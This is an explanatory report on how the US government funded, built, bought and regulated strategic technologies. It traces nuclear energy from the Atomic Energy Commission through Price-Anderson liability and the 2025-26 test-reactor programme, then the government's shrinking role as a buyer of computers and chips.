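# Government-built and privately built strategic technologies, and who owns their risks

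## What it means to build a technology and to own its risks

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave one new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and of every plant that produced it, except small research installations. In 2026, private companies develop and sell frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and no federal agency has comparable control over it.

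Strategic technologies are those that can shift military or economic power between states. The American government built or bought some of them, such as nuclear weapons, early computers and rockets. Firms brought others to market, such as the commercial internet, consumer drones and social media. Oversight of these technologies is uneven, and one common explanation is that the state takes charge of the dangers of what it makes and is slow to take charge of anything else. Nine American cases bear on that explanation: nuclear technology, computers and chips, space launch, the internet, strong cryptography, biotechnology, consumer drones, social media and frontier AI. Comparing them requires defining what it means for the state to "make" a technology and for an agency to "take charge" of its dangers.

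### Funder, builder, operator, buyer

Four parties can claim to have made a technology. The funder pays for the research, the builder makes the first working product, the operator runs the technology, and the buyer purchases it or what it produces.

Even under the atomic monopoly of 1946, no single body held all of these. The Commission owned the production plants, but Congress authorised it to hire contractors to run them. Those contractors had to file reports, accept frequent inspection, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and ask permission before subcontracting any work. The arrangement survives today in 42 federally funded research and development centres. A firm, university or non-profit administers each centre, and the federal government provides all or much of the money, according to *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) from NCSES, the National Science Foundation's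 statistical office.

The roles are split among different parties for practical reasons. A government that wants a rocket may lack the engineers and factories to make one, so it hires a company that has them. An agency may pay for years of research with no customer in view, and a firm may turn the results into a product long after the grant has ended. Once the product has civilian uses, other customers appear and the state becomes one buyer among many. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists government as one of four markets for AI, alongside enterprises, consumers and AI companies' internal use.

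Each role also gives the state a different kind of influence. A funder can attach conditions to its money, and in 1946 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to require health protection, reporting and inspection in its research contracts. An operator can give orders to its staff. A builder learns how the technology works, and how it fails, before most other people do. A buyer can put requirements into a contract, but they have little effect unless the seller needs the sale. A sole buyer, which takes all or nearly all of an industry's output, can set its terms, while a minor customer, whose purchases are a small part of a firm's revenue, mostly has to accept what the firm offers.

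Several technologies that people usually call private began with public money. The internet is the clearest example. AAU's *Federal Investment in Science* (2026) credits federally funded research with 25% of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War. The AAU is an association of research universities and has an interest in a high number, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the general point does not depend on it. Knowing that companies built a technology tells us about only one of the four roles.

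### Four tests of risk ownership

A risk owner is the government body that has a legal mandate to prevent a technology's harms, has powers to act on it, and takes the blame if it fails. Blame is hard to measure. Four other things can be looked up in statutes and budgets:

1. Does a law tell a named agency to prevent the harm?
2. Can that agency stop the activity, or change how people carry it out?
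3. Can it find out what is happening, through reports, inspections or tests, without depending on the operator's goodwill?
4. Who pays for the harm: the operator, its insurers, the victims or the taxpayer?

The Atomic Energy Commission's mandate covered health and explosion hazards as well as military security. It had the power to enforce its safety standards, since Congress ordered it to recall material from anyone who ignored them. It got information from its contractors' reports and its own inspectors. Congress addressed payment later, in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act to set rules for accident claims against the new commercial nuclear industry.

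The parties that pay for an accident can be quite different from the agency that holds the mandate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now licenses commercial reactors, but it does not pay first if one fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the order of payment. The plant's own insurance covers the first $500 million of damage to the public. After that, the owners of all 95 reactors in an industry pool owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion together, and a 5% surcharge can bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle damage beyond that sum, and the Act names no source for the money. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that the Act gives victims an assured source of compensation, which ordinary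 lawsuits might provide slowly or not at all. No American accident has come near the cap, so experience has not settled the argument. The costliest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that $140 million in private insurance was available at the time.

An agency may pass some of the tests and fail the rest. An office that receives reports but cannot order anything can only observe, and an agency with strong powers but no inspectors will tend to act after the damage is public. In AI, the government's lack of information is a current concern. CNAS points out that each firm decides what safeguards to put in its AI models, and recommends that the government require companies to disclose certain severe risks, particularly from models they use only in-house, where no customer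 or journalist would notice a problem.

### Licensing, lead agencies, indemnification and dual use

Licensing forbids an activity until an agency approves it. A company may not operate a commercial reactor until the NRC has given it a licence. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* defines licensing to include suspending, revoking, amending and setting conditions on a licence, so a licensing agency can also require changes to an activity already under way without banning it.

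A lead agency is the agency that a law or presidential order names to coordinate the others on a subject. Quantum research has such an office. The National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026) describes how Congress created a National Quantum Coordination Office inside the White House science office in 2018 and authorised research centres at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. A lead agency can call the other agencies together, but the title alone gives it no power over companies, such as the power to license them.

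Indemnification is a government promise to pay damages above the amount a firm must insure. Space launch is the simplest example. The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* oblige a launch company to cover the maximum probable loss from a launch, by insurance or by proof that it can pay. Under the next section of the code, *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the government pays successful claims by outsiders above that amount, up to $1.5 billion plus inflation since 1989. The promise has limits: Congress must provide the money, and the government will not cover wilful misconduct by the company. Congress used its annual defence bill to extend the arrangement through September 2028, SpaceNews reported. The contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites have a more generous deal, since the department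 may indemnify them for their entire liability, currently up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can still fine them for breaking safety rules, which keeps some pressure on a contractor that will never pay for an accident itself. (For non-profit contractors, the fines cannot exceed the management fee.)

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Fissionable material is an example. The 1946 Act let the Commission distribute it for medical treatment and research, but never in a quantity sufficient for a weapon. Quantity gave officials a workable way to separate the two uses, which few other dual-use technologies offer. For example, the same software can find security flaws for a user who wants to repair them and for one who wants to exploit them.

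### Who pays for American research

A long shift in who funds research and development (R&D) in the United States underlies the individual cases. Federal funding peaked relative to the size of the economy in 1964. NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) reports that the federal government paid for 67% of national R&D that year and business paid for 31%. Business overtook the federal government in 1980 and has stayed ahead since. In 2024, according to the newest National Science Foundation figures, the federal government paid $185.9 billion of an estimated $993 billion, or 19%, and business paid 75%.

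The National Science Board's dollar series, converted to percentages, also allows a comparison between who paid for the work and who did it:

| Year | Federal share of funding | Business share of funding | Business share of work performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 67% | 31% | 68% |
| 1980 | 47% | 49% | 68% |
| 2000 | 25% | 69% | 75% |
| 2024 | 19% | 75% | 77% |

The last column barely changes. Firms already did about two thirds of American R&D when the federal government was paying for two thirds of it. In the 1960s the government was mainly a funder, and company laboratories produced much of what people remember as government technology, under government contracts. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) reports that, adjusted for inflation, firms carried out $44.6 billion of the $78.4 billion in federally funded R&D in 1964, well over half. By 2024 they carried out $28.3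 billion of $148.2 billion, about a fifth, and most of the rest went to federal laboratories and research centres and to universities. Companies now pay for most of their own research, so conditions in federal research contracts apply to much less of what they do. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) concludes that the Pentagon, which once drove the work, must now seek out commercial inventions and adapt them.

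The federal share fell even though federal spending nearly doubled in real terms, because business spending grew much faster. The totals also combine very different kinds of work. About two thirds of R&D is experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products, and companies dominate it. In basic research, which seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, the federal government still paid 40% in 2024 and business paid 34%, compared with 58% and 19% in 2000. Business already pays for more of basic and applied research combined. NCSES's *Federal Funding for Research Increased from 2010 to 2022* puts the federal share of that combined total at 63% in the mid-1960s and 34% in 2022, when business paid half.

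The 2024 numbers in this series are estimates, NCSES changed how it sorts business research by type in 1998, and some companies tightened their reporting in 2023. These are reasons to ignore movements of a point or two, but they could not produce a fall from 67% to 19%. A larger limitation is that a national total combines every field from drugs to software, so we need the history of each technology to know who paid for it.

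### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that who builds a technology determines which agency takes responsibility for its dangers, and how soon. One plausible mechanism is that a state that builds first gains the expertise and staff to manage the danger, and has nobody else to blame for it. CNAS's account of nuclear energy illustrates this. European academics supplied the first ideas, the wartime Manhattan Project turned them into weapons, and private companies entered only after a new law in 1954. By then officials had worked with the hazards for over a decade. With AI, CNAS observes, companies lead even while people are still discovering the technology's capabilities and risks.

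Control of a strategic technology may change hands as the technology ages. Jade Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), models the politics of such a technology as a life cycle in which the state, firms and researchers each pursue their own goals with their own resources. If that is right, a label such as "government-built" may describe a technology's early years accurately but not its later ones.

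Four rival explanations do without the builder:

- The kind of hazard decides, because sudden physical harm from objects that inspectors can count is easier to assign to an agency than slow harm spread through information.
- The timing of disasters decides, because Congress hands out responsibility after a catastrophe, whoever made the thing that failed.
- The law already in force decides, because a new technology falls to whichever agency has a statute that fits it, and to nobody if none does.
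- The state's share of purchases decides, because the government controls what it mostly buys and loses its grip as other customers arrive.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives some early support to the hazard explanation. It compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The differences it singles out include the security risks, how much agreement there is about them, the resources needed for development, and whether there are physical assets to control. Vermeer does not list who built the technology. The closest item is whether its uses are mainly public or private, which is more about who buys it. But he was looking for governance models that might suit AI, and did not set out to explain why one agency rather than another took charge.

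The explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same outcome. Nearly all of them would predict early state control of the atomic bomb, which was a government project, a catastrophic physical hazard and a product with a single customer. Cases where their predictions differ are more useful for comparing them, such as a technology the state paid for whose dangers no agency took on, or a private product that had a regulator from the start.

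## Nuclear technology: a state monopoly opened to private firms

In 1954 Congress let private firms own nuclear reactors but kept weapons production under government control. Nuclear technology has been a useful test since then, because two kinds of owner have handled the same hazard under different rules.

### From the Army to a civilian commission

The Army ran the wartime bomb programme through the Manhattan Engineer District and spent about $2 billion on it. Companies and universities did most of the work under contract. The chemical firm DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover any damage they caused. The state was therefore the funder, sole buyer and insurer before any atomic energy law existed.

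War Department officials began planning for peacetime in 1944. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, describes what followed as largely a struggle between military and civilian control. The department's bill reached Congress in the autumn of 1945 and implied that the military would dominate the proposed agency. Atomic scientists objected and demanded longer public hearings. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, drafted a rival bill, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 after months of compromise. The act put five civilians in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission. A Military Liaison Committee could challenge their decisions through the service secretaries, and the President would settle the dispute.

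The U.S. Congress told the President to transfer all the government's atomic weapons, production plants, patents, contracts and technical files to the Commission. Under the Act, firms needed a licence to use atomic energy commercially. Before issuing one, the Commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Nobody could patent an invention useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. The Commission could make bombs only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year.

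The Act also made data on nuclear technology secret by default. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it for power, except what the Commission chose to release. A calculation in any of these fields was therefore secret from the moment someone wrote it down, whereas other documents normally become classified only when an official decides they need protection. People later called this rule "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States faced up to life in prison, or death if the jury recommended it. Contractors could not give employees access to the data until the FBI had investigated each one's character, associations and loyalty.

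These rules made the Commission the only candidate to manage nuclear risks. It had the plants, the material, the files, and contracts with most of the people who understood them. A state health department could not check the Commission's work without restricted data, and the Commission decided who saw that data. Congress had not looked for the agency best at protecting the public. *Atomic Energy Acts*, by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, points out that experts in 1946 did not consider nuclear technology a public safety threat, and that Congress wrote its few safeguards mainly because it feared someone would divert material from government plants. Congress gave the Commission a strong mandate to prevent the spread of bomb material, and responsibility for public health came with it.

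All this fits the idea that whoever builds a technology owns its risks, but one clause suggests that the government took ownership because of the hazard. Congress wanted control of plutonium no matter who made it, so the government's title covered any fissionable material produced in future, including material from privately financed research. The government would compensate the owners of that privately financed material.

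### Private reactors and leased fuel

The full monopoly lasted eight years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which left less for extreme secrecy to protect. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. He also wanted American industry to build power plants. Republicans on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had been drafting amendments since 1950. Congressional Democrats argued unsuccessfully that only the government should run nuclear plants.

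Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a private company could own a reactor if the Commission gave it separate approvals to build and operate it. To be approved, a plant had to provide adequate protection and pose no undue risk to the public, but the Act scarcely defined those terms. Murphy (1986), in *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, describes how the Commission slowly worked out its rules through the regulatory process. This was harder than running a monopoly, because an owner can tell a contractor what to do, whereas a licensing agency needs standards it can defend in court. The Commission had to write those standards for designs that hardly anyone had operated.

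The first large civilian plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. The Commission owned the reactor, while the local utility, Duquesne Light, supplied the site and the turbine and ran the station. Even in fully private plants, the government owned the fuel and the Commission leased it to utilities. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964 and made it compulsory for power reactors from the middle of 1973. The government kept control of uranium enrichment, which can also produce bomb material, until it sold its enrichment company in 1998. It gave up control roughly in order of the danger of misuse, starting with reactors and ending with enrichment.

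### Who pays for a reactor accident

After 1954 firms could own reactors but could not buy enough insurance for them. In March 1957 the Commission published a study in which Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could, at worst, cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The Commission thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but there was no operating record to prove it. Private insurers would offer at most $60 million of cover per plant, and manufacturers told Congress that they would not continue without protection.

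Congress answered with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. The operator had to buy the $60 million of insurance. The government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody owed victims anything beyond the resulting cap of $560 million. Taxpayers thus stood behind 89% of the money. The present system, which the NRC sets out in its guide to nuclear insurance, replaces the government's layer with the reactor owners' pool. Four hypothetical accidents show how the two sets of rules divide the bill:

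| Rules and total damage | Private insurance | Reactor owners' pool | Government | Damage above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 rules, $300 million | $60 million | no pool | $240 million | none |
| 1957 rules, $7 billion | $60 million | no pool | $500 million | $6.44 billion |
| Current rules, $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | none | none |
| Current rules, $20 billion | $500 million | $15.76 billion | none | $3.74 billion |

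In the $10 billion accident, the owners would owe $100 million for each reactor, within their limit of about $158 million. The $20 billion accident would exhaust the pool and its surcharge, leaving $3.74 billion for Congress to deal with.

The government withdrew from the arrangement gradually. In 1975 Congress created the owners' pool, at $5 million per reactor, and had federal coverage shrink as the number of reactors grew. By late 1982 the country had 80 licensed reactors. Their $400 million, plus $160 million of private insurance, equalled the old $560 million cap, and federal coverage fell to zero. Congress later raised the contributions sharply. The old cap would be worth roughly $6.5 billion today, so the present cap is about two and a half times as high in real terms.

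Owners contribute to the pool only after an accident, and because each reactor's contribution is limited to about $25 million per year, paying it in full would take more than six years. Once payments pass 15% of the money, a federal court has to approve a plan for which claims are paid first. Victims have few alternatives, since ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

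Whether the cap is high enough depends on the accident. Three Mile Island cost a small fraction of the cap. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation alone for the Fukushima meltdowns would reach 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, or more than four times the American cap.

### Promoting and policing

The 1954 Act gave the Commission the task of encouraging nuclear power as well as regulating its safety. According to the NRC's *History*, the Commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry. In principle one agency can do both, because a serious accident would ruin the industry and a sensible promoter therefore cares about safety. The two tasks conflict when safety requires extra time or money and nobody yet knows how large the risk is.

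This happened as early as 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental fast-breeder reactor, named after Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway, and at first refused to publish the advisers' letter. Labour unions sued, won in the appeals court and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but nobody was injured. The Commission may have been right that it could settle the open questions during construction, but it was also a sponsor of the technology, and outsiders could not judge its decision without the letter it had withheld.

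Later critics came from the Commission's own laboratories. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts how John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two experts at its Livermore laboratory, argued from 1969 that the small amounts of radioactivity that reactors release in normal operation could raise cancer and genetic risks. In 1971 the Commission proposed stricter limits on releases. The next year, at hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of its specialists testified that they doubted the evidence that the systems would work. The NRC's official history of 1963 to 1971 calls the Commission's position a "statutory conflict of interest".

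Congress broke up the Commission in 1974. The Department of Energy's account of its own origins attributes this to doubts about having one agency handle both licensing and development, and to the energy crisis, which made politicians want better coordination of all energy programmes. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) names the bill's sponsor as Representative Holifield, who had championed atomic energy for decades. He evidently did not see the split as an attack on the industry, which could expect to benefit from a regulator that the public trusted.

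President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, development and weapons production. The second agency became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977.

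Congress made the change four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, without an American disaster to force it. This suggests that Congress can assign responsibility before a catastrophe. The change followed years of hearings, lawsuits and dissent, which were possible because licensing a private plant left a public record. *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, a law-journal article on the reform, asked whether the new regulator would guard the public interest. This was a reasonable question, since the agency started with much of the old one's regulatory staff. Weapons plants produced no comparable record, and Congress left them with the developer.

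### Fallout and the weapons sites

The nuclear weapons programme suggests that ownership did not make the state careful. Between 1951 and 1962 the Commission carried out about 100 nuclear tests above ground in Nevada while assuring people downwind that they were safe. When fallout fogged film that Kodak made in New York State, the company threatened to sue, and the Commission agreed to warn film manufacturers about upcoming tests. It gave families near the test site no such help in protecting their milk, and many children took in radioactive iodine by drinking it. In the Pacific, the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year.

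Victims of a state programme also had a weaker position in court than victims of a private firm. In 1984, in a case about plutonium contamination at a Kerr-McGee plant, the Supreme Court held that a state could make a federally licensed nuclear firm pay punitive damages. People who blamed fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada for their cancers won at trial the same year, but an appeals court threw out the judgment in 1987 because federal law shields the government from suits over its policy choices. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, let it lapse, and revived it in 2025. The fund has paid more than $2.5 billion.

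Production left a larger mess than testing. Hanford has about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, and more than 60 of them have leaked or probably leaked. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air for a secret monitoring experiment, and local people found out only in 1986. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, officials disclosed in 1983 that they could not account for about two million pounds of mercury. FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado in 1989. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

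The Energy Department's estimate of the remaining clean-up cost has exceeded $500 billion since 2019. That is about thirty times the maximum the reactor industry and its insurers would have to pay for one accident, and taxpayers will pay for nearly all of the clean-up. A separate programme for sick weapons workers, which Congress created in 2000, has paid out more than $20 billion.

Some of the damage reflects the period, when the Commission was making plutonium in a hurry and using waste practices that private chemical companies also used. Private nuclear firms have had bad accidents too. In July 1979 a dam failed at a company's uranium mill near Church Rock, New Mexico, and sent more than 90 million gallons of radioactive water into a river. But the weapons plants went longer without an outside check. The NRC had no authority over them. The department and its predecessors wrote the safety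 rules, judged compliance and set the production targets that competed with safety. They also argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plants from ordinary hazardous-waste law, until a federal court rejected the claim in the Oak Ridge case in 1984.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 drew attention to the Energy Department's ageing production reactors, and in 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board has its own experts and a right of access to weapons sites. It can investigate and make recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must answer publicly, but it cannot fine a contractor or close a plant. It therefore passes the information test of risk ownership but mostly fails the power test. Private reactors had had a separate regulator with licensing powers since 1975, thirteen years before the government's own plants got an advisory board.

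### What central control achieved

The Commission's defenders can point to its record on theft, the risk that Congress cared about most. The United States had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1967, and there is no public record of anyone stealing one. Making bomb material requires large plants, rare inputs and a great deal of electricity, so an agency that owned every plant and every gram could keep accounts more easily than a regulator of many private owners could. The accounts were weakest where private firms handled the material. In 1965 the Commission found that a company processing government uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for about 200 pounds, much of it weapons-grade. Investigators never established whether someone had stolen it or the plant had lost it in pipes and waste.

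Secrecy has a more mixed record. Spies inside the wartime project helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb by 1949, and Britain, which the 1946 Act cut off from American data, tested its own in 1952. Secrecy probably slowed countries and groups without spies or large weapons programmes of their own, though it is hard to show by how much. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when other publications printed similar material.

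The same secrecy protected the Commission from embarrassment. An official memo of April 1947 ordered staff to withhold documents about experiments on human beings if their release might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The reasons for keeping weapon designs secret do not justify withholding those documents, or hiding the iodine release at Hanford for 37 years. State ownership worked fairly well against theft, where the government and the public had the same interest, but badly against pollution, which the government itself was causing.

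### Test reactors outside ordinary licensing

In May 2025 President Trump changed the division of labour that Congress had set in 1974. In one executive order, he told the NRC to rewrite its rules and weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), he also told the agency to confine its independent safety advisers to novel or noteworthy matters. Their predecessors had doubts about the Fermi reactor. Another order allows private firms to build and run test reactors without an NRC licence.

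The legal argument depends on the word "research". Under the 1974 law, the NRC licenses reactors meant to demonstrate that a design suits commercial use. In the Federal Register's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), the President found that advanced reactors serve research purposes if they sell no power and the Energy Department has sufficient control over them, and so fall under the department's jurisdiction. He told the department to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of each reaching criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026.

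The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, and for each one its officials do the work the NRC would do for a commercial plant. World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026) describes the late stages for one company, in which the department approves a full safety analysis and then holds a readiness review before it allows operation. World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reported that another firm, Oklo, passed that review in July and could then load fuel. Oklo's reactor in Caldwell County, Texas, reached criticality in August. On 12 November, World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported that the department had lifted the last restriction on running it.

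Four reactors that the department had authorised were critical by the deadline: Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250, Deployable Energy's Unity and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X (Department of Energy, 2026). Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, but its demonstration was at zero power, meaning the reactor produced almost no heat. Engineers can use such a test to confirm the physics of the core, but they learn little from it about how the plant would behave if cooling failed at full power.

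The Energy Department is now responsible for the safety of these reactors. It has the legal mandate, it can refuse or withdraw approval, and it reviews the companies' analyses itself. It is less clear who would pay for an accident. The order contains no clause on liability, and the department's generous indemnity for its contractors covers a pilot reactor only if the company's agreement with the department provides for it. A firm that wants to sell electricity from the design still needs the NRC's approval.

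Supporters first point out that the old system built little. Idaho National Laboratory has the main responsibility for testing new designs, and according to the order, it finished its last new reactors in the 1970s. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026) blames "regulatory paralysis" and cites the four reactors as proof that a faster route works. Supporters also have a good engineering argument, since a small reactor provides measurements that paperwork cannot. The government had also authorised dozens of test reactors at its own sites long before the pilot programme.

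Critics object to the speed of the reviews and doubt their independence. *Trump's Nuclear Push*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, mentions safety advocates' objections to the compressed timelines and to proposed changes in radiation standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, warned in May 2025 that the orders would weaken independent oversight. In June the President dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department promotes the reactors it reviews. It works to a deadline the President set, and must give each applicant a team that helps speed its application and reports directly to the Energy Secretary. The safety board that Congress created in 1988 covers only defence facilities, so it does not oversee the pilot reactors.

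An NRC rule of 22 October 2026 lets a commercial applicant cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the Pentagon as evidence that its reactor design is safe (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The Energy Department's reviews therefore now matter beyond the test sites. The President had asked for this change, and wanted the NRC to review only risks that the other departments had not already addressed. Applicants must still show how the earlier approval meets NRC requirements, and must account for any change in the design, the site or the safety assumptions. The rule saves duplicate work if the first review was sound, but an error in that review could now pass into a commercial licence. The rule also fits poorly with the legal basis of the pilot programme, because a test that helps a company obtain a commercial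 licence looks much like a demonstration of commercial suitability.

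## Computers and chips: how the state went from sole buyer to minor customer

Firms have never needed a federal licence to build or sell a computer, as they do to run a commercial reactor. The government influenced computer makers mainly through its spending, which funded much of the industry's early work but accounted for a shrinking share of its later sales.

### Military customers for the first machines

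In 1943 the US Army hired the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, because its human calculators could not keep up with the demand for artillery firing tables. The engineers finished the machine in late 1945, after the war, and it cost almost $500,000. Its first big job was a set of hydrogen-bomb calculations.

SAGE, the air-defence system of the 1950s, was far larger. The Air Force wanted a network of computers that could combine radar reports from across the continent and direct fighters towards Soviet bombers. MIT engineers designed the system, and IBM won the contract to manufacture its computers. IBM earned roughly $500 million from SAGE during the 1950s, learned to mass-produce magnetic memory, and later used the experience to build a reservation system for American Airlines. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) write in *Mathematics, Technology,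 and Trust*, their history of computer security, that the American military was the world's most important single customer for computers from the 1940s onward.

The government had less to do with inventing the integrated circuit, or chip, which combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 without federal funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out a practical way to manufacture them the next year. At the time, the armed services were funding other approaches to miniature electronics, including a $26 million Army programme. Some inventors were wary of the military. Bell Labs told the military about the transistor only a week before the public announcement because it feared officials would classify the device, according to *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics (Slomovic 1988).

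The government mattered to the chip industry mostly as a customer. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. Private customers were more doubtful, and IBM left them out of its new System/360 computers. Slomovic gives the sales figures, and the average prices come from the economist John Tilton:

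| Year | Total sales | Government purchases | Government share | Average price per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $3.32 |
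| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The government's shares for the first three years are estimates, and Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price in 1963 lower, at about $20, but the trend is clear. Government purchases rose every year, while private purchases grew from almost nothing to $197 million. Large early orders let manufacturers learn to make the chips more cheaply, and the lower prices attracted other customers. A start-up called Scientific Data Systems shipped the first computer with integrated circuits in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Without the government, chips would probably still have reached the market, perhaps a few years later, because telephone exchanges and large computers needed them too.

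The government's share of all semiconductor purchases peaked at 48% in 1960. It was 6% in 1973 and 12% in 1977, and common estimates now put the Pentagon's share of the world chip market at 1% or 2%. Military orders also became less attractive to chipmakers. The armed services wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and wanted firms to keep supplying the same chip as long as a weapon was in use. In 1979 the Pentagon started its own programme to develop faster military chips, and it had spent nearly $1 billion on the programme by 1988. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they expected security restrictions on what they could sell to others.

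In computers, the government remained a very large customer for longer. It was still the world's largest single user in 1987, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), and had spent more than $15 billion on computing equipment and services in 1986. But IBM alone had revenue of about $51 billion that year.

### How a buyer's leverage weakens

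A customer has leverage over a firm when the firm would lose more by refusing its demands than by meeting them. Suppose a chip maker has sales of $100 million a year and earns a profit of 20 cents on each dollar. The government asks for inspections and safety features that would cost the firm $5 million a year, and will take its business elsewhere if the firm refuses. Three of the government's historical market shares give very different results for this imaginary firm:

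| Government share of sales | Sales lost by refusing | Profit lost by refusing | Cost of complying | Better choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (integrated circuits, 1962) | $100 million | $20 million | $5 million | Comply |
| 37% (integrated circuits, 1968) | $37 million | $7.4 million | $5 million | Comply |
| 12% (all semiconductors, 1977) | $12 million | $2.4 million | $5 million | Refuse |

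The firm breaks even when the government accounts for 25% of its sales. More generally, it should comply if its profit on sales to the government is greater than the cost of complying.

Whether the firm agrees to a change depends largely on whether that cost grows with the firm. If the change takes a one-time $5 million, a firm with $1 billion in sales would make it even for a customer that accounts for 12% of sales, since it would otherwise lose $24 million in profit. If the change makes every chip slower or more expensive, the cost grows with sales to other customers, who may not want the change. The firm could instead make a special version for the government, but then a few government orders would have to cover its whole development cost.

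The threat to leave also has to be believable, so the government needs another supplier or must be willing to do without the product. And even a buyer with leverage gets only what it asks for. In the 1960s the Air Force asked for chips reliable enough to guide a missile, and had no reason to ask for features that would protect other people's computers.

### The Ware report and the search for a secure machine

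Early computers ran one job at a time, so the armed services could protect secrets by locking the room. In the 1960s time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, and one user's program might be able to read another user's data. In 1967 a defence contractor proposed selling time on a computer it used for a classified aircraft project. The Pentagon discovered it had no policy on this and set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND.

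Ware's panel reported in February 1970 that existing technology could not protect secrets on a computer shared with people who lacked security clearances. The panel did not expect ordinary commercial software to solve the problem, because its designers had not built in security controls. The Pentagon classified the report, which kept it from most of the people who wrote that software.

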